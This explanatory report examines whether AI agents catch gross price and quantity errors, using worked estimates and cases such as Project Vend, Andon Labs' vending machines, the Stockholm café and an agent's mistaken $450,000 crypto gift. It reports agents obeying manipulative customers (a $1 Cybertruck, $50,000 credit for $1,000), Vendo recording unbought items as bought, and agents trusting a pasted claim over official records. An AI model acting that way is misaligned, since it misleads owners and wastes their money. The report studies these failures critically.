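# Do AI agents check prices and quantities against common sense?

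## What it takes to check a price or a quantity for sense

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools to do things like place orders, set prices, move money, send messages and run code. It works over many steps with little human direction. Businesses have begun to give agents small shops and purchasing budgets to run, so an agent's arithmetic mistakes now lead to wrong deliveries and bank transfers. Many of these mistakes are subtle, but some are so large that a person with no expertise could spot them, such as a price far below what the goods cost or a payment a thousand times too big.

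People catch errors of that size with a sanity check, a quick test of whether a number could be right, without recomputing it exactly. A diner billed $4,000 for two bowls of soup calls the waiter before adding up the items. Whether agents do the same matters more as they get more money to spend, and depends on several abilities that are easy to confuse with one another.

### Where an agent's numbers come from

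The model only reads and writes text. Software around it supplies the instructions and a description of each tool. The model writes a request, such as an order with an item, a quantity and a price. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This loop may run for hundreds of steps.

Numbers enter the text an agent works from in four ways. The owner's instructions contain a few ("never hold more than $500 of stock"). Tool results contain many more. For example, a stock database may return a cost of 4250, and the model has to work out whether that means dollars or cents. Supplier messages are free text from people who may be careless or want a higher price. The agent also produces its own numbers when it converts a unit, adds a markup or totals an order. Once in the text, all these numbers look alike, so if the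 agent miscalculates a unit cost at step 12 and writes it in its notes, it treats that cost as an established fact when it reads the notes at step 90.

Software returns an error message for some bad input, such as a word typed into a quantity field. A silent error is a wrong value in the normal format, which produces the usual confirmation instead of an error message. Mistakes in price and quantity tend to be silent because a form that accepts 25 will usually accept 2,500 as well.

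### Units, ratios and rough estimates

A number on its own can't be absurd. CodeSignal's *Identifying Measurement Parts*, a beginners' lesson from an online teaching platform, splits every measurement into a numeric value, a unit and the attribute measured. In "this sack weighs 25 kg", the value is 25, the unit is kilograms and the attribute is weight. The unit is the agreed amount that the number is a count of. A price's unit includes both the currency and what the money buys, such as a can, a case of 24 cans or a kilogram, though people tend to overlook the second part.

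An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Two numbers differ by n orders of magnitude when their ratio is about 10 to the power n. For example, $5 and $5,000 differ by three orders of magnitude, and two numbers with a ratio of 16 differ by about 1.2 (the base-10 logarithm of 16).

Judging a number requires a reference value, which is a rough figure, recalled or looked up, for what the quantity should be. CodeSignal's *Sanity Checking Measurements* reduces the check to recalling such a figure, comparing the stated value with it, and looking at the ratio. A ratio of 10 or 100 points to a slipped decimal, and a ratio that matches a conversion factor, such as the 2.2 between pounds and kilograms, points to a mix-up of units. In the lesson's example, a product listing gives a kitchen table's weight as 350 lb, about four to seven times the typical 50 to 80 lb. That ratio is only a reason to look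 again, because a table with a marble slab on iron legs might really weigh 350 lb.

A gross error is a number so wrong that general knowledge is enough to reject it. In this report, that usually means a number that is wrong by a factor of ten or more, or that falls on the impossible side of a limit such as cost. A false alarm is the rejection of a sound number.

Often the reference value isn't known and has to be estimated. A Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, approximates an answer by multiplying a few rough, known quantities. Suppose an agent is ordering paper cups for a small café and has no sales history. The café surely sells more than 50 coffees a day and fewer than 500. The textbook publisher OpenStax recommends taking the geometric mean of two such bounds (multiply them, then take the square root), which gives about 160 cups a day, or roughly 1,000 a week. OpenStax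 accepts one significant figure, and in most cases the order of magnitude is enough. An order for 2,000 cups would therefore be unremarkable, but an order for 1,000,000 would be wrong whatever the true sales are, since even at 500 coffees a day the cups would last more than five years.

Margin, finally, is price minus cost, divided by price. A can that costs $1 and sells for $2 has a margin of 50 per cent. Cost can't fall below zero, so margin can't exceed 100 per cent, but it has no lower limit: sell the same can for 25 cents and the margin is −300 per cent. (Markup divides the same difference by cost instead, and a markup of 300 per cent is perfectly possible.)

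### Five kinds of gross error

Gross errors in buying and selling fall into five kinds, according to the knowledge needed to reject them. All five examples are fictional.

- Wrong unit: a bakery's agent needs 25 kg of flour. The supplier's form counts in sacks of 25 kg, the agent enters 25, and 625 kg arrives.
- Wrong scale: a German wholesaler quotes 1.250 euros for a refrigerator, where the point marks thousands, as is usual in German. The agent lists the refrigerator at €1.25.
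- Mispriced good: an agent lists a laptop at $12 because it copied the price of the carrying sleeve one line below. Currency and decimal places are in order, but no working laptop costs $12.
- Impossible margin: a vending agent buys cans at $3, sells them at $2 and reports a margin of 50 per cent. It has lost a minus sign.
- Physically useless quantity: an agent buys 400 litres of fresh milk, at a fair price, for an office of ten people with one refrigerator.

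The kinds overlap somewhat (625 kg of flour may be useless to a small bakery too), but they differ in how much outside knowledge an agent needs. For the cans, it needs only the two prices, which are already in its records. For the milk, it needs to know roughly how much people drink, how big a refrigerator is and how soon milk turns sour, none of which appears on the order form.

### A tungsten cube, worked in full

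People buy solid tungsten cubes as desk ornaments because they are surprisingly heavy, and one AI-run shop sold them at a loss. Suppose an agent is about to list a cube 1.5 inches on a side for $20.

An inch is 2.54 cm, so the 1.5-inch side is 3.81 cm and the volume is 3.81³, or 55.3 cubic centimetres. Tungsten has a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre, about the same as gold, so the cube weighs about 1.07 kg.

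The next thing to check is the price of the metal, where the units are easy to confuse. Shanghai Metals Market's *Chinese tungsten market sees broad-based decline amid weak supply and demand* (2026), a weekly report on a single market, gives ore concentrate in yuan per tonne, tungsten powder in yuan per kilogram, European prices of ammonium paratungstate (APT, a refined tungsten salt) in dollars per metric ton unit, and ferrotungsten in dollars per kilogram of contained tungsten. A metric ton unit is a hundredth of a metric ton, or 10 kg, of tungsten trioxide. It contains 7.93 kg of tungsten, according to Saloum (2026) in *Tungsten*, the yearly summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS).

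The floor is based on the price of concentrate, the cheapest form in which a manufacturer can buy new tungsten. Concentrate is ore that a mine has crushed and sorted but not refined. Shanghai Metals Market's *One Market, Two Prices* put concentrate delivered to China at about $738 per metric ton unit on 9 October 2026. Each unit contains 7.93 kilograms of tungsten, so the price is $93 per kilogram of tungsten, and the cube holds $99 worth.

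The true cost is well above $99, because somebody still has to refine the concentrate, turn it into powder, press and sinter the powder, machine the cube and ship it. The $738 is based on a 10 per cent deduction from the Chinese domestic price, but Shanghai Metals Market gives a range of 0 to 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, the ore in the cube comes to $77. A seller who charges less than that is losing money at current prices, bought the metal long ago, or isn't selling solid tungsten.

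Other prices from September and October 2026 provide a check on the calculation. At 910 yuan per kilogram, the Chinese average for the week of 18 September, the cube needs about $145 worth of powder. AZoMining's *Western Tungsten Prices Trade at 3.74 Times China's, MetalMiner Finds* (2026) gives the price of Chinese APT as $74.43 per kilogram on 26 October. APT is about 70 per cent tungsten by weight, so the cube needs $113 worth. The cost of the material rises with each stage of processing, as it should, from $99 for concentrate to $113 for APT and $145 for powder.

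So $20 is impossible as a profitable price, and the agent should stop. But suppose that it reads "1.5" as centimetres:

| | Side of 1.5 inches | Side of 1.5 centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 55.3 cm³ | 3.4 cm³ |
| Weight | 1,067 g | 65 g |
| Tungsten at $93 per kg | $99 | $6 |
| Margin at a price of $20, counting ore only | about −400% | about +70% |

The listing has now passed the agent's sanity check. Confusing inches with centimetres changes a length by a factor of only 2.54, which is nowhere near a gross error, but it changes the volume by a factor of 2.54³, or about 16.4. Someone who followed CodeSignal's rule about conversion factors and looked for 2.54 in the ratio of the two weights would therefore not find it.

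Misreading the price unit causes an even larger error. If the agent reads $738 per metric ton unit as $738 per metric ton, tungsten appears to cost 74 cents a kilogram, and the price floor for the cube drops to 79 cents, which almost any price would exceed.

### The wrong price that looks right

A price of $20 for the cube would have been far too low in any recent year. Saloum lists yearly average prices for tungsten concentrate at Rotterdam from 2021 to 2025, which range from $225 to $380 per metric ton unit. Even at the lowest average, the ore in the cube cost $30. An agent with only a vague, outdated idea of the tungsten price would still be right to question $20.

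A price of $60 per cube covers the ore at every one of those yearly averages, since the ore never came to more than $51. It doesn't cover the ore at October 2026 prices, even by the cheapest route and with the largest deduction. China restricted exports in between. According to USGS, APT in the European Union averaged $445 per metric ton unit in June 2025 and had reached $862 by December. In August 2026 the price-reporting agency Argus assessed it at $2,780 to $3,100 in Rotterdam. At those prices, the tungsten in one cube would cost $60 in June 2025, $116 in December and about $400 in August 2026.

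A price check needs the right market as well as the right date. AZoMining reports that Rotterdam APT cost 3.74 times as much as Chinese APT in late October 2026, compared with an average of 1.24 times between September 2021 and June 2025. A buyer in Europe could look up a current Chinese price and still be wrong by nearly a factor of four.

Nobody can catch an error like this by looking at "$60", so missing it doesn't show that an agent lacks common sense. The agent needed a current price from the right place. Old reference values can also lead an agent to reject a correct price. Argus put Rotterdam tungsten concentrate at $2,400 to $2,600 in mid-August 2026, about ten times Saloum's average of $252 for 2024. An agent that remembered the 2024 price and rejected anything ten times higher would wrongly flag the 2026 quotation. Tungsten is an extreme case, since few prices move tenfold in two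 years. Still, language models learn their reference values from text that stops at some date, and only a lookup can update them.

### Four steps, and why the failures look alike

A successful check has four steps. The agent has to know the reference value, from memory, a lookup or a Fermi estimate. It has to notice the mismatch by comparing the number with that value when it encounters the number. Then it has to report the mismatch to someone who can settle it, and act on it by holding the order or correcting the price.

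An agent in a working shop needs unprompted detection, which means noticing a flaw when the instructions do not say that there may be one. No owner writes "one of today's invoices is wrong" into the instructions. An agent can also do one of the last two steps without the other. For example, it might change 25 sacks of flour to one without telling the owner, which is a fine correction unless the owner had a large wedding order and really did want 25.

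If the agent sells the tungsten cube for $20, the sales records won't show which of several things happened. The agent may not have known what tungsten costs. It might have answered "about $100 a kilogram" if asked, but never compared that figure with the price in its listing. It may have made the comparison and found the price odd, but said nothing because the owner had asked for cheap desk toys. Or it may have told the owner that $20 looked too low, then listed the cube at that price without waiting for a reply.

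The records alone aren't enough to tell them apart. The agent's messages will show whether it raised a concern before going ahead. Its written reasoning, if the owner can read it, may show a doubt that it never passed on, though a model can also fail to write a doubt down. Separating ignorance from inattention requires asking the same model, in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention the shop, what a kilogram of tungsten costs. Asking whether the listing looks right wouldn't settle it, because that question prompts the comparison that the agent may have skipped.

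It matters to the owner whether the agent didn't know the price or knew it and didn't check, because a live feed of metal prices would help only in the first case. A clean record is weak evidence that an agent checks. As long as every incoming number is sound, an agent that checks nothing runs the shop as well as one that checks everything.

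## Gross errors made by agents running shops, cafés and wallets

Most of what the public knows about gross errors by agents comes from a few small businesses. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by giving them real shops and real money, was involved in all of them except a cryptocurrency wallet that a private developer set up. For each error, it is useful to ask which of the four steps failed: knowing, noticing, reporting or acting.

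### Prices below cost

In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The experiment followed a simulated vending business that Andon Labs had built to test models. The real shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, "Claudius", decided what to stock and what to charge. It could search the web, email a wholesaler (in fact Andon Labs), keep notes and change prices at the checkout. It could also talk to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the messaging service Slack.

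One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others started ordering metal cubes too. According to Anthropic, the agent quoted prices without research, and some were below cost. The steepest fall in the shop's net worth came when the agent bought a lot of cubes to resell for less than it had paid. Anthropic doesn't say what the cubes cost or sold for, so outsiders can't calculate the size of the error, but any price below cost counts as a gross error.

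The agent seems to have failed at different steps of the check at different times. When it quoted its prices, it had no reference value and didn't use the search tool that could have supplied one. When it was buying the cubes, it knew the cost and could have compared it with the quoted price by a single subtraction. It may have treated the prices it had promised as fixed. If so, it should have told the customers about its mistake or not bought the cubes.

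In other cases a customer noticed the error. The agent charged $3.00 for a Coke Zero, which is a normal price for a cold drink but an absurd one here, because a staff refrigerator next to it held the same drink for free. The agent kept the price even after a customer pointed this out. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. When an employee objected that employees made up about 99 per cent of the customers, the agent agreed and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

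Customers had told the agent what was wrong with the cola price and the discount, so its failure was that it didn't act on what they said, or didn't stick to its decisions. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. It also blames poor memory and a lack of business tools, and the agent got better tools in a second phase of the project.

The agent also missed a good price. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. A six-pack costs $15 online in the United States, so the margin would have been 85 per cent before delivery. An offer of nearly seven times the usual price might well be a joke or a typing error, so a careful shopkeeper would have asked the customer to confirm it and then placed the order. The agent said only that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions.

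Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies. One of the agents, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. When a customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu, the agent said yes, for $1, and added it to an order that already included three tungsten cubes for $3.

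Another customer wanted store credit, and the agent suggested $50 of credit for $1. A third, whom the report calls Ben, asked for a thousand of these deals. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. When Ben told it to do the maths correctly, it correctly multiplied 50 by 1,000 and agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just bought.

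Somebody then asked the agent whether the happy hour was financially viable. The agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert that put the cost of the orders at about $493,345 and the revenue at $40. The cost was about 12,000 times the revenue. The agent asked for guidance and ended up cancelling the orders.

This record separates knowing a price from using it to check an order more clearly than most. The agent could roughly estimate the cost of its orders once somebody asked about the money, so it either knew what a Cybertruck costs or could easily find out. It hadn't used that information to check its orders before then. Even the alert contained an error that a second look would have caught. It listed Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection" after the agent had let him pay with credit.

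### Supplies that nobody could use

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent named Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make and serve the coffee, and Mona hires staff, applies for permits and orders supplies. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Mona's instructions as basic: run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if needed.

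Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' list of the agent's stranger purchases, which includes 120 eggs for a café with no stove, 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes, 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the oddest items.

A café with a stove could get through 120 eggs in a few days, but this one had no way to cook them, so the mistake wasn't really about quantity. To see the problem, the agent would have needed to know about the café's kitchen. When the baristas explained it, the agent suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Telling the agent about the missing stove wasn't enough, because it then made a mistake that ordinary knowledge about eggs would have prevented.

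The agent ordered canned tomatoes because fresh ones were spoiling too fast. If a sandwich takes 50 grams of tomato, 22.5 kg is enough for 450 sandwiches, which is a large stock but not an absurd one. But canned tomatoes are soft and wet, and these were meant for fresh sandwiches. According to Daily Sabah, no dish at the café used them. A check on quantity alone would not have caught either the egg order or the tomato order.

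The napkins and gloves look more reasonable under a Fermi estimate, though they sound just as silly. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports sales of 44,000 kronor in the first 14 days, or about 3,140 kronor a day. It also reports that a customer paid $952 in advance for 300 coffees, or about 30 kronor each at the article's exchange rate. The average purchase was probably between that price and 100 kronor, which is enough for a coffee and something to eat. The geometric mean of those bounds is 55 kronor, which gives 57 purchases a day.

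Suppose also that each purchase uses two napkins, and that one purchase in three includes food for which the barista puts on a fresh pair of gloves.

| Average purchase | Purchases a day | 6,000 napkins last | 3,000 gloves (1,500 pairs) last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kronor | 105 | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 55 kronor | 57 | 7 to 8 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 100 kronor | 31 | 14 weeks | 20 weeks |

The 44,000 kronor may include payments for prepaid coffees and the $317 that a startup paid to have a pastry named after it. If so, daily sales without that money were about a quarter lower, and the supplies would last a little over a third longer.

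So the agent bought enough napkins to last between one and five months. That's a lot for a tiny café, but napkins and gloves don't spoil. By the factor-of-ten standard, 6,000 napkins would be a gross error only if the right order was 600 or fewer, about five days' worth on the middle estimate. The agent over-ordered, but a human manager who wanted to save on delivery might have bought the same amount.

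Sales later fell. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days. At 10 sales a day, 6,000 napkins would last ten months and the gloves would last fifteen. Repeating the April order now would be much closer to a gross error.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that the ordering problems probably come from the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can read at once. When an old order no longer fits, the agent has no record of it. This doesn't explain the eggs, but it fits PYMNTS's report that the agent placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. If the napkins also came in several orders, each one may have looked sensible, and a sanity check would have needed the running total to catch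 the problem.

The agent notices some of its mistakes, but late. Andon Labs reports that the agent often sends suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. Willison objects that such experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, and wants a human to approve any action that affects outsiders.

Some of the costlier mistakes were probably too small for a sanity check to catch. On some days the agent ordered far too much bread. A check for tenfold errors would miss an order for twice as much bread as the café can sell, even though half of it would go stale. On other days the agent missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders.

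By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT 5.5. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that the agent now double-checked the stock down to the box, but it had ordered no cinnamon buns and most of the menu was unavailable. It had also arranged a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery by a driver who had no key or door code. These mistakes have little to do with counting stock, though one reporter's visit isn't enough to compare the two models.

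In June the café had 18,486 kronor left of its 300,000 starting budget. Much of the money went on setting up the café, so the loss is poor evidence about the strange orders. Tuutti adds that on many days the fees for running the model equal or exceed the café's revenue.

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, opened in the same month as the café. Its agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the founders gave it $100,000 and a debit card and told it to make a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times story, describes candles of every shape and size, and Bloomberg Law ran the headline *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The Star doesn't give the number of candles, so the order may have been a gross error or just a bad guess about what customers wanted.

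The Star reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Three employees who each used two a day would take more than five months to get through them, so this was another large order that somebody could eventually use. Listing them was the stranger mistake. An agent that has lost its note about the bathroom could mistake 1,000 identical items in a shop's stock for merchandise.

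Luna's business forecast deserved a sanity check too. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent said it could turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. At $7,500 a month, or $250 a day, the rent alone would require selling nine of the shop's $28 mugs every day, before paying for the mugs or the staff. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Here too the balance is weak evidence of over-ordering, because five months' rent is $37,500, which would account for most of the fall if the rent comes out of that account.

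### A gift 1,500 times too large

In February 2026 an agent named Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger about $450,000 in cryptocurrency when it meant to give about $300. Its developer ran it on OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to tools and keeps it working without supervision. The developer gave it a Twitter account and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers created a cryptocurrency token in the agent's name and sent the agent 5 per cent of the supply.

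When people begged for money on Twitter, the agent would often buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, send it to one of them and post a teasing comment. One person asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana network's currency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens but then sent all the tokens in its wallet, about 52 million, which were worth roughly 1,500 times as much as the intended gift.

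People outside the project could see the transfer but not the agent's logs. One theory was that the agent meant to send about 52,000 tokens but made a decimal error and sent a thousand times as many. That was a reasonable guess for a ratio in the thousands, but the numbers fit only loosely. If 52 million tokens were worth $450,000, then $300 bought about 35,000 of them, and a thousandfold error would have sent 35 million. The price may have moved enough to explain the difference, but it's harder to explain why a decimal error would produce exactly the number of tokens in the wallet.

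In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer, pashpashpash, gives a different account. That morning the agent had stopped working because a tool name in its conversation history exceeded a 200-character limit. The model's provider rejected every request that included the history, so the developer had to start a new conversation. OpenClaw normally prompts the model to save important facts to files before condensing a long conversation, but the agent crashed before that happened. The surviving files described the agent's personality and tools but didn't mention the 52 million tokens.

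The developer told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. This restored its habit of giving money to beggars, but not its knowledge of what the wallet held. It bought tokens for the new gift before checking the balance. When it then saw a balance of 52 million, it assumed it had just bought them all.

This is the better explanation because it accounts for the exact amount and comes from someone who could read the logs, the same person who gave the agent the money. But it explains only how the agent came to believe the wrong number. The agent could have rejected that number without remembering the earlier conversation. If $300 had bought 52 million tokens, each would have cost less than a thousandth of a cent. The market price was nearly a cent, and the agent had just made a purchase at that price. It could have caught the error by doing one division or by checking the dollar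 value of what it was about to send.

So whichever theory is right, the agent failed to notice its mistake. A record of the old balance would have prevented this error, but checking the value of the gift would have caught it whatever the cause.

The $450,000 is the market value of the tokens, and selling 5 per cent of the supply at once would probably have raised less. The agent also earned a fee whenever people traded the token, and the mistake attracted a lot of trading. According to pashpashpash, the agent's wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

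### What these cases leave open

These accounts don't include how many errors the agents caught, or how many prices and quantities they got right. By August 2025 Andon Labs' seven vending machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods. At $3 to $5 an item, that's roughly 3,000 to 5,000 items, and the safety report describes only a few bad deals. An agent could have one disastrous happy hour in that time whether it checks most of its prices or none.

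There's no human comparison either. Andon Labs says of the $1 Cybertruck that "a human would never make such a mistake", which is easy to believe. It's less obvious that a first-time café owner would order the right number of napkins, and nobody ran a second café under a human manager to find out. But Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has since told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he doesn't think humans can run the machine much better. He gave no measurements, and his company is now offering its platform to other businesses.

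Some of the customers were also trying to trick the agents. Anthropic says that its employees tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and Andon Labs reports that most of its machines face several such attempts a day. Ben corrected the agent's arithmetic to get a worse deal for the shop. Accepting $1,000 for $50,000 of credit fails a sanity check whoever is asking, but an ordinary shop would have fewer customers like Ben, so the number of failures in these offices is a poor guide to the number elsewhere. The café's eggs and tomatoes are better evidence of how agents would do elsewhere, since there is no sign that anyone talked the agent into buying them.

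An agent that resists tricks can still lose track of quantities. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that told it to treat a request as official. But Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several real orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then rushed to order everything the night before the event.

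The public mostly hears about the absurd cases. Andon Labs runs the café to expose failures, and the baristas set up a shelf for the funniest ones. The shelf would not show a small error, such as a sandwich priced 15 per cent too low, or one the agent corrected in time, such as an order for 6,000 napkins changed to 600 before it was sent.

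## Four explanations of the errors and what each predicts

The agent that agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 could work out roughly what its orders would cost once someone asked. This suggests that the model has the figures but accepts what people tell it (unused knowledge). One happy hour is weak evidence, though, and there are at least three other explanations. Agents may not have the figures at all (missing knowledge). The errors may come from weak models and poor tools that are already being replaced (a passing weakness). Or the check may belong somewhere other than the agent, because the evidence often isn't in anything the agent can read (misplaced duty).

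These aren't rival camps. Anthropic argued for two of them in the same article.

### Missing knowledge

Language models learn numbers much as they learn words. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, argues that this damages their sense of size from the start. A model reads text in chunks called tokens, which are usually based on how often characters occur together, regardless of place value. The number 12345 may be a single token while 12346 splits into 123 and 46. The model's initial representations of number tokens don't place 10 between 9 and 11. The training text also contains many round numbers and small integers but few long or unusual numbers. Ni blames this combination for errors such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9.

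Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, similarly concluded that the numerical skill of the models they tested is closer to "sophisticated pattern-matching" than to flexible thought. The models did well at basic arithmetic but struggled with a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four given numbers.

Knowing how big a number is doesn't tell anyone how big a refrigerator is. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, in *From Words to Worlds*, calls language models "knowledgeable but ungrounded", because they have read about the physical world without moving around in it. Li writes that even models that take in images rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. (Li's company, World Labs, builds the kind of model that the essay recommends instead.)

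Many prices hardly appear in the training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of rarity leads to errors on arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its first round of training. The wholesale price of an obscure part is a bit like a birthday, but prices do follow patterns. Someone who has never bought a dishwasher can still guess that it costs more than $30. The result therefore gives more reason to expect wrong prices than to expect prices wrong by a factor of ten.

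The argument about numerals is the weaker half of this explanation. The numbers 9.11 and 9.9 are only 9 per cent apart, so confusing them is far from a gross error. When Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, all three were better at recognising and comparing numbers than at calculating with them. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes basic comparison as "effectively solved" in almost all the models tested. An agent that has both figures for the tungsten cube, $99 of ore and a $20 price, can almost certainly tell which is larger, so the more likely problem is that it doesn't have the $99 figure.

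### Unused knowledge

The opposite view is that the model has the knowledge but something stops it from using it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found this on a small scale. They asked seven small models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A simple classifier that read the models' internal states picked the larger number over 90 per cent of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. The internal states contained the information, although that doesn't prove the models could have used it.

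Why would a model ignore what it knows? One answer is that developers train models to do well on tests, and most tests give no credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them mark answers simply right or wrong, with nothing for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. Answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

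p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs nine points. A shop owner faces much the same sum: if a bad order loses nine times what a good one earns, the agent should go ahead only when it's more than 90 per cent sure.

Kalai and colleagues were explaining why models make up facts. To apply their argument to flawed orders, we have to add that exam questions rarely contain impossible premises, so a model that learned from exams has had little reason to look for them. *AlphaEval* (2026) describes a similar pattern in purchasing. When procurement problems had no feasible solution, most agent responses gave an invented "best effort" answer, which the paper calls a completion bias.

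The other answer is that developers train models to be helpful, partly by rewarding responses that people rate highly. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* points out that assuming the user is right is one way to appear helpful. Anthropic already suspected that this training contributed to its shopkeeper agent's errors, and later compared the agent to "a friend who just wants to be nice".

The clearest evidence comes from a medical study, *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to do things like explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o went along with all 50 requests. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, each refused 47 and gave the right reason. These are old models, but it's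 hard to explain the change by missing knowledge, since a reminder can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

Agents can also defer to a piece of text. In a test from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), someone pasted in a claim that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. Grok 4.5 read the company record, which listed 0.92 as the approved rate and the external treasury feed as the only source that could show a later change, but it still accepted the claim. A 4 per cent change is too small for any sanity check to catch, but an agent that trusts a pasted claim over the official record may do the same when the figure is absurd.

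### A passing weakness

In June 2025, after its shop had lost money, Anthropic saw "clear paths to improvement" for most of the failures. It expected better tools and instructions to fix many of them, and it expected rapid general improvements in models to help too. If that's right, gross errors will become less common even if nobody works out exactly what caused them.

Six months later, Anthropic had moved the shop to newer models and given the agent a browser for checking prices and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. But it's unclear how much the better models contributed, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions over the same period, and its employees were getting tired of pressing for discounts.

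Better models may also look things up more often. *RetailBench* (2026) measured how often agents consulted all the important evidence, such as demand and stock, before placing an order or changing a price. GPT-5.5 did so for 97 per cent of its actions and Grok 4.3 for none. Both models are fairly recent, so the gap suggests that language models don't inevitably skip the evidence, and that newer models aren't necessarily more careful.

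*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives less weight to ability, rejecting the idea that a more capable agent is simply a better bargainer. It treats the model's capability, provider and configuration as separate choices that a business has to get right.

### Misplaced duty

Besanson (2026) argues in *SARC-DQ* that many of the errors the first three explanations attribute to the model occur because the agent isn't given the information it needs to avoid them. A supplier's price that is 120 days out of date looks like any other price. Only the date on the record shows that it is old, so if the software passes the agent only the price, a more capable agent is no better able to notice. Besanson writes that "Capability does not buy skepticism", and a purchasing experiment with four Claude models suggests the same.

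Besanson sets out the argument as an inequality. Let ε be the probability that an action rests on seriously wrong data, and let ρ be the highest probability that such data leads to a seriously wrong action. The share of wrong actions from this source is then at most ε × ρ. Now add a gate, which is software that checks each action before it takes effect. If the gate detects a fraction d of the bad data and replaces a fraction s of what it detects with a correct value, the limit falls to

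ε × ρ × (1 − d × s).

For example, if 5 per cent of actions rest on bad data and up to 60 per cent of those go wrong, at most 3 per cent of all actions go wrong as a result. A gate with d and s both at 0.9 cuts that to about 0.6 per cent. A better model won't raise d if it never sees the date. It may raise ρ, because an agent that follows prices closely will also follow a wrong price closely. An agent that ignores prices is safe from bad ones, which Besanson calls the "incompetence shield".

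An agent can also lack the evidence because it looked in the wrong place. *FinVerify* (2026) describes an agent that took Walmart's figures from the wrong table and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9 per cent, when it had risen by 65.6 per cent. *FinVerify* calls for independent checks, because asking a model to criticise its own work still relies on the model under test.

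A second model may not be independent enough to catch the first one's errors. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that one wrong value in a valid format raised the error rate by 22 percentage points. Software that had the correct values could measure this increase, but models acting as judges detected only a fraction of it. Anthropic saw a similar problem when it gave its AI shopkeeper a manager that ran on the same model. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

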